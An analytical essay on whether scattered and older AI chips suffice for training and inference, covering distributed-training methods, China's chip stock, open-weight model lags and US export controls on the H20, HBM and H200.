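Chips that remain in service for years mostly stay where their owners first installed them. Many of China's chips are in small, separate groups, which Somala considers poor for training but good enough for inference. Whether he is right depends on how much data the chips working on a task have to exchange and how quickly that data must arrive.

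### What has to communicate with what

Pre-training makes the heaviest demands. A cluster usually trains many copies of the model at once on different text, and after each step it averages the corrections from all of them. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one set of corrections is 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. The usual averaging method sends about twice that over each copy's connection, or 2,240 gigabits. (Engineers measure network speeds in bits, and a byte is eight bits.)

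*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists cloud offers in which H100 servers exchange data at 3.2 terabits a second. The exchange takes 0.7 seconds at that speed, but 37 minutes at 1 gigabit a second (Gb/s), the paper's figure for servers rented from two different providers. At the slower speed, the exchanges alone would take seven years in a run of 100,000 steps.

Frontier models are also too big for one chip, so the chips that share a copy have to exchange data within each step. Engineers put the heaviest traffic on the fast links inside a server and the rest on the slower network between servers (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model this way on 16,384 H100s. A single fault could stop all the chips, and the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

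Serving a model that fits on one server requires almost no network bandwidth outside that server. The chips inside exchange data constantly, but only questions and answers go in and out. A token is about four bytes of text, so a server that generates 10,000 tokens per second sends out about 40 kilobytes per second. Another server running the same model can be on a different continent, because the two don't need to exchange data.

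A very large model split over several servers is harder to run on scattered chips. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 93 layers. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, all but one of them contain experts, and the model uses 16 of 896 for each token. If an operator put half the experts in one city and half in another 1,000 kilometres away, nearly every layer would need at least one expert from the other city.

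Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fibre, so each layer adds a 10-millisecond round trip before the next can begin. Over 92 layers, this adds 0.92 seconds to every token, however much data the link can carry. Inside a data centre, where a message takes a few microseconds, the same 92 round trips take about a millisecond in total.

The operator can reduce the delay by giving each city a consecutive block of layers, so that a token travels between cities once per block. With three cities and 25 milliseconds per trip, a user gets at most 13 tokens a second. The operator can therefore split a copy over slow links, but it runs slowly and needs extra memory for the caches of all the requests in progress. An operator with enough chips in each city for a complete copy has no reason to split one.

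Independent agents are much like separate requests, since they exchange only text. Moving an agent to another site takes longer, because the new site must receive the agent's cache or process the whole text again. At 1 Gb/s, a 500 MB cache takes four seconds to send. An operator can avoid most of this delay by keeping each agent at one site until its task is done.

### The smallest useful unit

To contribute, a group of chips must have enough memory to hold a complete copy of the model. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 GB. The 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for every 32 numbers, which raises the total to almost 1,490 GB, and developers usually keep some parts of a model in a more precise format. Thunder Compute's *kimi k3*, a guide from a chip rental company, puts the actual requirement at about 1,560 GB.

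The table shows this divided by each chip's memory. An operator normally uses whole servers of eight chips, and the leftover memory can hold caches.

| Chip | Memory | Chips needed for the parameters | Eight-chip servers | Memory left for caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 GB | 20 | 3 | 360 GB |
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 3 | 360 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 2 | about 700 GB |
| B200 | 180 GB | 9 | 2 | 1,320 GB |
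| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 1 | about 740 GB |

Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, has as much memory as the B300, so six would also be enough. The A100s, H100s and H200s would also have to convert the 4-bit parameters as they run.

The slightly older Kimi K2.6 takes up much less memory, about 555 GB according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, so it fits on one server of eight A100s or H100s. Four H200s have 564 GB, which leaves almost nothing for caches. To make room, the REAM version's developer shrank the model to 422 GB by merging some of its experts, but warns that the full model gives better answers.

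Separate groups of chips that can each hold a copy of a model can still serve far fewer users per chip than a large cluster. Six H100 servers can run two separate copies of Kimi K3, which leaves 720 GB in total for caches. If a fast network joins the six servers, they need only one copy of the parameters and have 2,280 GB for caches, enough for about three times as many requests. With Kimi K2.6, joining two servers makes room for more than four times as many requests. These ratios are upper limits, because communication between the servers slows the joined system.

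### Reinforcement learning across distant sites

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its attempts at problems through inference, which can run on scattered chips if the updated parameters reach them in time. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) tried this in *INTELLECT-2* with a model of 32 billion parameters. Contributors' machines around the world generated attempts at mathematics and programming problems, while one trusted cluster calculated the updates.

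Sending the 62 GB of parameters to all the machines took 14 minutes on average, at about 0.59 Gb/s. The machines kept generating attempts during the transfer, using parameters that were at least two steps old. In preliminary tests on a much smaller model, a lag of up to four steps did not slow learning. The training cluster needed about 22 minutes for each step in the shorter of the two main experiments, so it was rarely idle. The scattered machines did 4.5 times as much arithmetic as the cluster, or more than 80 percent of the total.

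At the same speed, sending a trillion-parameter model would take almost eight hours per step. Work in 2026 greatly reduced the amount of data to send. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 percent of the parameters the inference chips use do not change in a typical step.

The reason is that the training chips store each parameter precisely, but inference usually runs on a 16-bit version, which rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of the parameter's value. For a parameter of 0.02, that is roughly 0.00008. A typical step in reinforcement learning changes a parameter by about 0.000003, so the 16-bit version changes only after many steps in the same direction. The training cluster therefore has to send only the few values that changed, and the inference chips end up with exactly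 the same parameters as if it had sent everything.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, this cuts each transfer from 14 GB to 140 MB. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that keeping the chips busy 90 percent of the time then takes a link of 0.2 Gb/s instead of 20 Gb/s. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports a roughly hundredfold reduction. Ruan and colleagues used the same effect to train models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions of North America, Europe and Asia. Their system came within 9 percent of the speed of an ideal single data centre.

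The method has also worked on a much larger commercial model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which sells a programming assistant, trained a 1.04-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The inference ran in clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After every step, the training cluster uploaded a handful of gigabytes of changes to the model to ordinary cloud storage, and each inference cluster downloaded them. At INTELLECT-2's speed, 5 GB would take just over a minute to send.

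Cursor's run is close to the frontier in model size, although Cursor thinks rival models of similar ability are probably larger. The report doesn't give the number of chips or the total computing, so we can't compare those. The inference clusters were also professionally run sites rather than leftover groups of chips. Still, attempts can take up most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and Cursor's run shows that they can happen an ocean away from the training cluster.

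### Pre-training across distant sites

Pre-training changes parameters by perhaps a hundred times as much per step, so rounding hides far fewer of the changes. Researchers instead let each site train its own copy for many steps before the sites compare results. If $M$ sites all start from parameters $\theta$, and site $m$ arrives at $\theta_m$, the simplest version of the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m)$$

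When $\alpha$ is 1, the new parameters are the average of the sites' results. The sites communicate less often, but their copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Each site held a complete copy of the model, trained it for 20 minutes (30 steps), and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. It sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded to two bits each, and carried the rest over to the next round.

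Avraham and colleagues let much smaller machines help train their model, Pluralis-8B. They divided it into seven blocks of layers, and each machine held only one block. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, but this did not stop it. The table compares both runs with INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that Lidin and colleagues use as a benchmark. The last column uses the rule in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* that training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

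| Run | Parameters | Machines | Connection | Efficiency | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers of eight H100s | Internet | Computing 82% of the time | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 servers of eight B200s | 0.5 Gb/s down, 0.11 Gb/s up | Computing 94.5% of the time | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | Internet | 63% as many tokens per unit of computing as an H100 cluster | 2.6 × 10²² |

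The first two efficiency figures account only for time lost to communication, not for any loss of quality from comparing results less often. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much data.

These runs are far below frontier scale. Ord estimates that the reinforcement learning for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, used about $10^{26}$ operations. That is about 200 times as many as all of Covenant-72B's pre-training and almost 4,000 times as many as Pluralis-8B's. Reaching that scale by adding sites of the same size would mean averaging thousands of copies of the model, while Covenant-72B's training averaged at most 20.

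Larger models also need larger sites. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips must store corrections and running averages as well as the parameters. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that is 45 TB, or the memory of 560 H100s, compared with 20 H100s to run it. Dividing the model among machines, as with Pluralis-8B, avoids the need for larger sites. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports another method that trained a model on 16 separate GPUs with 48 GB each, but the model had only 2 billion parameters.

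*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, with far better facilities, trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. In a simulation with eight data centres, the paper's method needed 0.84 Gb/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gb/s for conventional training. Models trained with the method averaged 64.1 percent in Google's tests, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training.

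Google's method can also combine old and new chips. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), describes an experiment with two generations of Google's own chips. The slowest groups of chips were 18 percent behind the fastest before the researchers added further variation. When every group had to wait for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. Letting the groups proceed at their own pace raised this to 100 percent, and the trained models had similar test scores.

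Frontier developers already train models across several buildings, but over links they have built for the purpose. Lockwood's *multicluster training* quotes Google's account of connecting large groups of chips within and between data centres so that they train in step. It also quotes a Microsoft executive who calls training across data centres, or even regions, "inevitable" at the largest scale. Each of these sites is itself a large cluster, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that scattered chips could do the same work.

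If the slow-link methods reach frontier scale, the fourth premise will matter less to the argument about inference. Scattered chips would then be useful for training too, so a shift from training to inference would raise their value less.

### China's separate groups of chips

In his essay for ChinaTalk, Somala adds that running open-weight models on scattered chips would let Chinese companies keep their best-connected clusters for developing new models. The technical part of this argument is sound for any group of chips that can hold a complete copy of the model. Cursor's results strengthen it, because such groups could also generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

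There is much less evidence that this is happening. Somala does not say how many chips are in separate groups, how large the groups are or how much inference they run. An Lin's remark about supposed clusters of 10,000 GPUs shows that they were poorly connected, but not that anyone later used them. The size of the groups makes a large difference. A group of eight A100s can run Kimi K2.6 but not the newer Kimi K3, so 10,000 A100s in groups of eight could hold 1,250 copies of K2.6 but none of K3.

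A group of 24 chips can hold Kimi K3 only if a good network connects its three servers. Many of China's chips are H800s, which have slower links inside each server than H100s. Avraham and colleagues describe how DeepSeek worked around slower links when it trained its V3 model, partly by limiting how many servers each token could be sent to. Software can therefore recover some of the loss, but DeepSeek had skilled engineers and a large cluster, and the owner of a small leftover group of chips may have neither.

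Combining different makes of chip takes more work, because software written for Nvidia's chips has to be changed to run on Huawei's. Moonshot has reduced this problem for its own model. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that the company's test environment included H200s and GPUs from other vendors.

When reinforcement learning runs on mixed hardware, tiny numerical differences between the inference chips and the training chips can cause a mixture-of-experts model to send the same token to different experts. Cursor had to record which experts were used during inference and use the same ones in training. Ruan and colleagues also found that some of the GPUs available from different clouds generated text two to three times as fast as others, so their system gives each machine a share of the work that matches its speed and connection.

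Separate owners also need a common service that sends each request to a site with room for it. Cloud companies already run such services across their own data centres, so the difficulty is mainly in ownership and contracts. A company that owns many groups of chips could coordinate them far more easily than hundreds of firms with one group each.

### Counting small sites

Ord expects inference to make oversight harder, because governments could no longer track frontier AI just by watching the largest data centres. A single copy of Kimi K3 running on 24 H100s draws only about 34 kilowatts, including cooling.

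Serving on a large scale is different, because dividing the work among sites does not reduce the total chips or power needed. Wccftech reported 1.4 agents per H200 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, a million agents would need about 700,000 H200s. If each draws as much power as an H100, the fleet would use about a gigawatt. If the fleet were divided among a thousand sites, each would still use about a megawatt, and all 700,000 chips would still appear in the manufacturer's sales.

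## Whether the chips already held are enough

The 700,000 H200s that would run a million agents equal about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That may be plenty or far too little, depending on whether the country needs the chips to meet a fixed requirement or a growing one. A fixed requirement is a set level of capability, such as the skill to break into a certain kind of computer network. When a requirement grows from year to year, it is usually because a rival keeps doing more, as when countries compete over how many people they serve, how many agents they run or how much research those agents finish.

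Suppose a holder cannot add chips and loses a share $r$ of them each year. Better models and software multiply the work that each remaining chip does by $a$ a year, while the requirement grows by a factor $d$. A stock that is large enough today stays large enough if

$$a(1-r) \ge d$$

For a fixed requirement, $d$ is 1. If a fifth of the chips go out of service each year, the holder can still meet the requirement as long as the remaining chips do 25 percent more work each year. Recent gains have been far larger. Ruiloba Portilla's lower estimate is that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 27-fold in a year. If old chips share fully in that gain, the chips remaining after one year can do about 22 times as many of the same jobs as the full stock could at the start.

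The holder may want to keep pace with a rival that uses the same models and software. The rival's capacity grows through improvements to these and through new chips, so $d = ag$, where $g$ is the factor by which its chip stock grows each year. The improvements cancel out, leaving $1-r \ge g$. A holder without new chips cannot meet this condition while the rival's stock is growing.

### Reaching a set level of skill

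An experiment by Epoch AI shows how small a fixed requirement can be. The researchers gave GLM 5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model worked out from the fixes how to attack unpatched browsers, then built web pages that could copy files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. It did this for six versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

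At September's H100 rent of $3.28 an hour, $1,000 pays for about 300 chip-hours, or 13 hours on three eight-chip servers. A group with only three servers would use them less efficiently than a commercial provider, which batches requests from many customers. But even if the group needed ten times as many chip-hours, it would have a working attack in less than six days.

Prices for a given level of skill also fall quickly, though by very different amounts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, compared prices on hacking tasks that both an open-weight and a closed model solved every time. In one comparison, the price fell by a factor of 45, from $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which had similar skill and came out five months later. In the other,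 it fell by a factor of 2.5, from $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 to $6.12 for GLM-5.2, which came out four months later. These are list prices from different companies, so they reflect profit margins and discounts as well as the cost of computing.

A comparison from October 2026 is closer to the second result. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's new model a score of 55, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot charged half as much per token as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5.

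A fixed level of skill can lose its value, however. Firefox users eventually receive the fixes, and defenders can use better models to find and repair other flaws. AISI ran part of its study on cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) with no active defenders. Breaking into well-defended networks year after year requires a model that keeps improving as the defences do. A dangerous pathogen design would probably keep its value for longer, because people cannot update their immune systems the way they update a browser.

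### Better models for the same chips

Installed chips can run any open-weight model that fits in their memory, so they become more useful whenever a developer publishes a better one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long these models take to catch up with closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis.

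On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

The lag is usually longer for hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October. More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger security measures. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights five months later. The table adds two averages from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

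| Date of estimate | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General capability | 93 days | Raschka |
| December 2026 | Hacking, on three cyber ranges | About 5 months | AISI |

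Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, possibly because developers train their models on material similar to the public questions. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

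By all these estimates, someone who needs a fixed level of capability would wait less than a year for it. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) therefore agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users.

Those who hold only a few chips benefit too, although the leading open-weight models are now too large to run on many servers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year.

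Catching up with last year's frontier is less useful to a country that wants to match its rival. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says that costs fall dramatically once an open-weight model can do a task, but that the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks". In Pilz and colleagues' model, too, the largest investor has something substantially better by the time an actor with a moderate budget catches up.

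### Longer answers, fewer copies

People who favour controls on new chips answer the claim that inference weakens the controls by arguing that it increases the need for computing. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, made this argument to Heim and the historian Chris Miller around the end of 2024 in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. Heim had pointed out that longer answers occupy chips that could otherwise serve other users. Schneider concluded that countries would need far more computing to get the benefits of AI, so test-time compute made the case for export controls "even stronger", and Heim agreed.

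Ord makes a similar point about the number of copies of a model that can run at once. If operators use 100 times as much inference on each task, the same chips can do only 1 percent as many tasks. One million H200s, each counted as one H100e, could run 1.4 million agents at the rate Wccftech reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.4 agents per chip. If an ordinary task takes an agent one hour, these agents would finish 33.6 million tasks a day.

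Let $S$ be the stock, $k$ the number of agents per H100e, $m$ the factor by which the operator increases inference per task and $h$ the hours an ordinary task takes. The number of tasks per day is

$$T = \frac{24\,S\,k}{h\,m}$$

With $m = 100$, the stock finishes 336,000 tasks a day. The total is the same whether the operator puts 100 agents on each task for an hour or one agent on it for 100 hours.

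Ord compares this with an equally capable model that got its ability from more pre-training. The figure of 1 percent is then too low, because the other model would be larger and need more compute to run. By his rule of thumb, 100 times the inference improves a model about as much as 25 times the pre-training. A developer who followed the standard rule for balancing model size against data would use that extra training on a model with five times as many parameters. The same chips could run only about a fifth as many copies of it, so the smaller model with extra inference would do about 5 percent as many tasks as the larger one.

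Operators can also save the extra inference for hard problems. If they use 100 times the normal amount on one task in a hundred and the normal amount on the rest, the average per task rises to only 1.99 times normal. The stock still finishes about 17 million tasks a day.

Test-time compute can make the ratio between two rivals' chip stocks matter more, though it does not change the ratio itself. Suppose two countries each have 10 million tasks a day that are worth giving to AI, and the first has one million H100e while the second has ten million. With ordinary answers, the first country can do all its tasks more than three times over, so the second country's larger stock gives it no advantage on this work. If every task needs 100 times as much inference, the first country can do 3.4 percent of its tasks and the second can do 34 percent. This supports Schneider's conclusion, provided that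 extra inference is worth having on a large share of tasks.

The shortage would last only if people kept finding new or harder work for the models, as they have so far. If the tasks stayed the same, better models and software would take 13 to 17 months to make up for a hundredfold increase in inference, with the cost of a given level of performance falling 27- to 73-fold a year.

Heim describes how a chip shortage could then reinforce itself. A company that can serve one million users instead of ten million collects less data and earns less money, so it can afford fewer chips for its next model. It also has fewer AI agents to help with its research. Heim estimates that ten times as much compute gives a company ten times as many of these "employees".

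Ten times as many agents may not produce ten times as much research, because some agents will duplicate each other's work and some experiments have to wait for earlier results. If output grew only with the square root of the number of agents, the company with ten times the chips would do about 3.2 times as much research. That would still be a large advantage if it lasted several years.

In the same conversation, Miller raised evidence that China might not have been short of chips. GPU rents were reportedly lower there than in the United States, and large Chinese technology companies other than ByteDance were not steadily increasing their spending on AI infrastructure the way American companies were. He thought either China had enough chips or demand was lower than expected. Smugglers' prices rose during 2026, which suggests that demand has since overtaken supply.

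### How many chips the Navier–Stokes proof needed

A mathematical result from September 2026 allows a rough test of both kinds of requirement. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, by developing a singularity in finite time, which is a point where the solution stops being smooth.

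The AI agents that found the proof took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI figures quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then needed another 17 hours to write and check a formal version. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) adds that roughly 10,000 agents took part and that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

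Together, the agents wrote an average of about 410,000 tokens a second, or 41 each. OpenAI has not published the model's size or the number of chips, so an estimate requires assumptions about both. The first four rows of the table use the benchmark in which a GB300 ran 57.5 agents and an H200 ran 1.4. The rows with a larger model assume that each agent needs ten times as much chip time as an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro needed in that benchmark.

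In the last two rows, "millions of dollars" is assumed to mean $2 million to $10 million of chip rent. The higher rent, at most $5.71 an hour per H100e, comes from Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's deal with xAI, leaving out the second site. The lower rent is the September rate of $3.28 an hour for an H100.

| Assumptions | Chips needed for 88 hours, in H100e |
|---|---|
| Model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, on GB300s | 430 |
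| Model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, on H200s | 7,100 |
| Larger model, on GB300s | 4,300 |
| Larger model, on H200s | 71,000 |
| $2 million at $5.71 an hour | 4,000 |
| $10 million at $3.28 an hour | 35,000 |

An estimate based on arithmetic alone falls at the low end. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If OpenAI's model used the same number, writing the tokens would take $8.5 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, which about 430 H100s can do at a tenth of their peak speed. This excludes the computation needed to read other agents' messages. Most of OpenAI's computing power was in Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, so the rows for H200s are a better guide to what someone with older chips would need to repeat the work.

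The whole range, from 430 to 71,000 H100e, is between 0.02 and 3.6 percent of the 2 million H100e that China had at the end of 2025. If China's chips did nothing else, they could run 28 projects at the top of the range at once, or about 2,800 in a year. A holder with only 7,100 H200s could finish one such project in about 37 days instead of 88 hours.

The compute used for a single success doesn't include the failures. OpenAI's agents worked on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, using a total of about 300 billion tokens. If they worked on all of these at once, they could have needed 2.3 times as many chips as for the single success, or about 160,000 at the top of the range, which is still only 8 percent of China's stock.

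A single proof takes a fixed amount of computing power, which many chip holders could supply. A country that wants to lead in mathematics needs more and more, because its rivals can use their chips on the next problem. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so with equally good models it could run about seven times as many proof projects.

Speed mattered even for this one problem. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with help from AI models. OpenAI started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and had its proof four days later. With a tenth of the chips, it would have needed until early October. Buckmaster and Alpöge published their results on 8 September, although they might have waited longer without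 the competition.

Some of the work behind the proof may also predate those 88 hours. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's programming tool for their drafts, and Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained its model on those drafts. OpenAI said that no one had looked at the pair's work. It said it was unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

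### Why installed chips depend on new training

The proof came from an internal model that OpenAI described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Nobody else could run the model, however many chips they had. China's stock of chips would have been large enough for the same project, but there is no evidence that any model then available in China could have completed it.

More attempts with a weaker model may not match what a stronger model can do. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have only about a 1 percent chance of producing even one success. AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The weaker model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, even though it could use up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI could not tell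 whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to plan over such a long task.

Models also have a stock, the weights that developers have already released, and a flow, the new releases. Released weights never wear out, and nobody can recall them. If new releases stopped, owners of installed chips could still improve the software and train the existing models further, but they would lose one of the main sources of the yearly gain $a$.

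Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same base as Kimi K3 and improved it with substantially more reinforcement learning, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). On a test of realistic office work that ranks models by comparing their results, K3.1 Pro scored 312 points higher than K3, 字母榜 reports. On the usual scale for such rankings, the newer model should win about 86 percent of direct comparisons. Three old H100 servers can hold either model, so their owner gets this improvement just by downloading the new one.

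Moonshot needed chips for that extra training. A supply control that delays such training in China therefore also delays improvements in what installed chips can do, including chips outside China that run Chinese models. The effect would be limited as long as other developers kept publishing open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, whose score a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. Without any Chinese models, the open-weight frontier would have been about six months behind closed models instead of three.

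A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict the release of weights at home as well. It would also have to prevent theft, because a trained model is only a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes, as Heim points out in the ChinaTalk interview.

Ord argues that if a model performs well only with a lot of inference, its released or stolen weights are less valuable to someone who wants to use it widely, because that person still has to pay for the chips. The expense does not protect against someone who wants only a few answers, since the weights provide most of what that person needs.

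Developers can also reduce a dangerous skill before they release a model. Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. The model still performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so the reduction did not keep it below the best closed models of June 2026.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests provides less protection, because users can often undo it once they have the weights. Some models rarely refuse such requests even without modification. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI.

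Restrictions on training or on publishing weights can therefore delay only capabilities that no released model has yet. GLM 5.3's weights are already public, so anyone with a few servers can keep using it to attack browsers after a fix is published but before an update delivers it.

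## What happened when controls were aimed at inference

Nobody can take back GLM 5.3's weights, but a government can still limit how many chips run models like it. The United States has restricted the supply of chips and memory suited to inference, and since November 2026 it has limited how much computing Chinese companies can rent abroad.

### A chip designed around the limits

The October 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security scored a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. The rule required a licence at a TPP of 4,800, and at lower scores for chips with high performance per unit of area. Nvidia designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400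 for chips with its performance per unit of area.

The rule set no limit on memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more than the H100 has. The table also includes the H200, which became important in 2026.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.4 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| 8-bit operations per byte read | 74 | about 590 | about 410 |

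The H20's faster memory gives it higher output than an H100 when each chip handles only a few requests at a time, and ChinaTalk adds that each user waits 25 percent less time between tokens. This advantage shrinks as batches grow. A model does about two operations per parameter for each request, so if parameters take one byte each, the H20 has enough arithmetic speed for 37 requests at once. Beyond that, arithmetic limits its speed. An H100 reaches the same limit at almost 300 requests. Mixture-of-experts models suit the H20 better because each request uses only a few experts. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 per layer, so a batch needs about 2,000 requests before the average expert receives 37 tokens.

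The H20 is much weaker at reading prompts, which depends on arithmetic speed, and takes almost seven times as long as an H100 to process the same prompt. It is therefore better suited to long chains of reasoning than to agents that keep reading large files, unless the operator assigns the reading to other chips.

Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers. ChinaTalk cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made more than a million in 2024, most of them probably for China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned in *The H20 Problem* that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were waiting for another 1.3 million, worth more than $16 billion. Those chips would have equaled only 195,000 H100s in computing power, but their combined memory bandwidth would have matched that of about 1.5 million H100s.

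In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, as IFP had urged. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. In July the government changed course and said it would grant licences, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and sales did not recover.

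Most of China's H20s therefore date from before April 2025. Somala had warned that a delay would let China stockpile chips that stay useful for inference, and the roughly one million H20s made in 2024 support his warning. The later licence requirement limited further purchases but took none of those chips out of service.

### Restricting the memory itself

The United States already controlled memory exports when it restricted the H20. A December 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that limit. But the rule did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so each H20 could carry 96 GB of HBM into China while a Chinese chipmaker could not import the same memory for its own processors.

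A shortage of HBM is especially damaging for serving. In the earlier example, eight linked H100s run a model with 70 GB of parameters, and each user needs a 500 MB cache. By the formula used there, the server has room for 1,140 users and generates about 6,000 tokens a second per chip. If each chip had half the memory and half the bandwidth, the server would have room for only 500 users and would generate about 2,600 tokens a second per chip, 56 percent less.

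If a chipmaker short of HBM put less memory on each chip, the chips' H100e rating would stay the same, and pre-training would usually slow down less than inference. The chipmaker can instead make fewer chips with full memory, which reduces both training and inference capacity.

Limits on HBM can slow the growth of China's inference capacity even if its factories can make enough processors. The limits don't affect chips already in use, which keep the memory they came with.

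### The H200 and a limit on bandwidth

In January 2026 the United States loosened its controls on a much better chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously presumed that it would refuse licences to sell the chip to China, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review.

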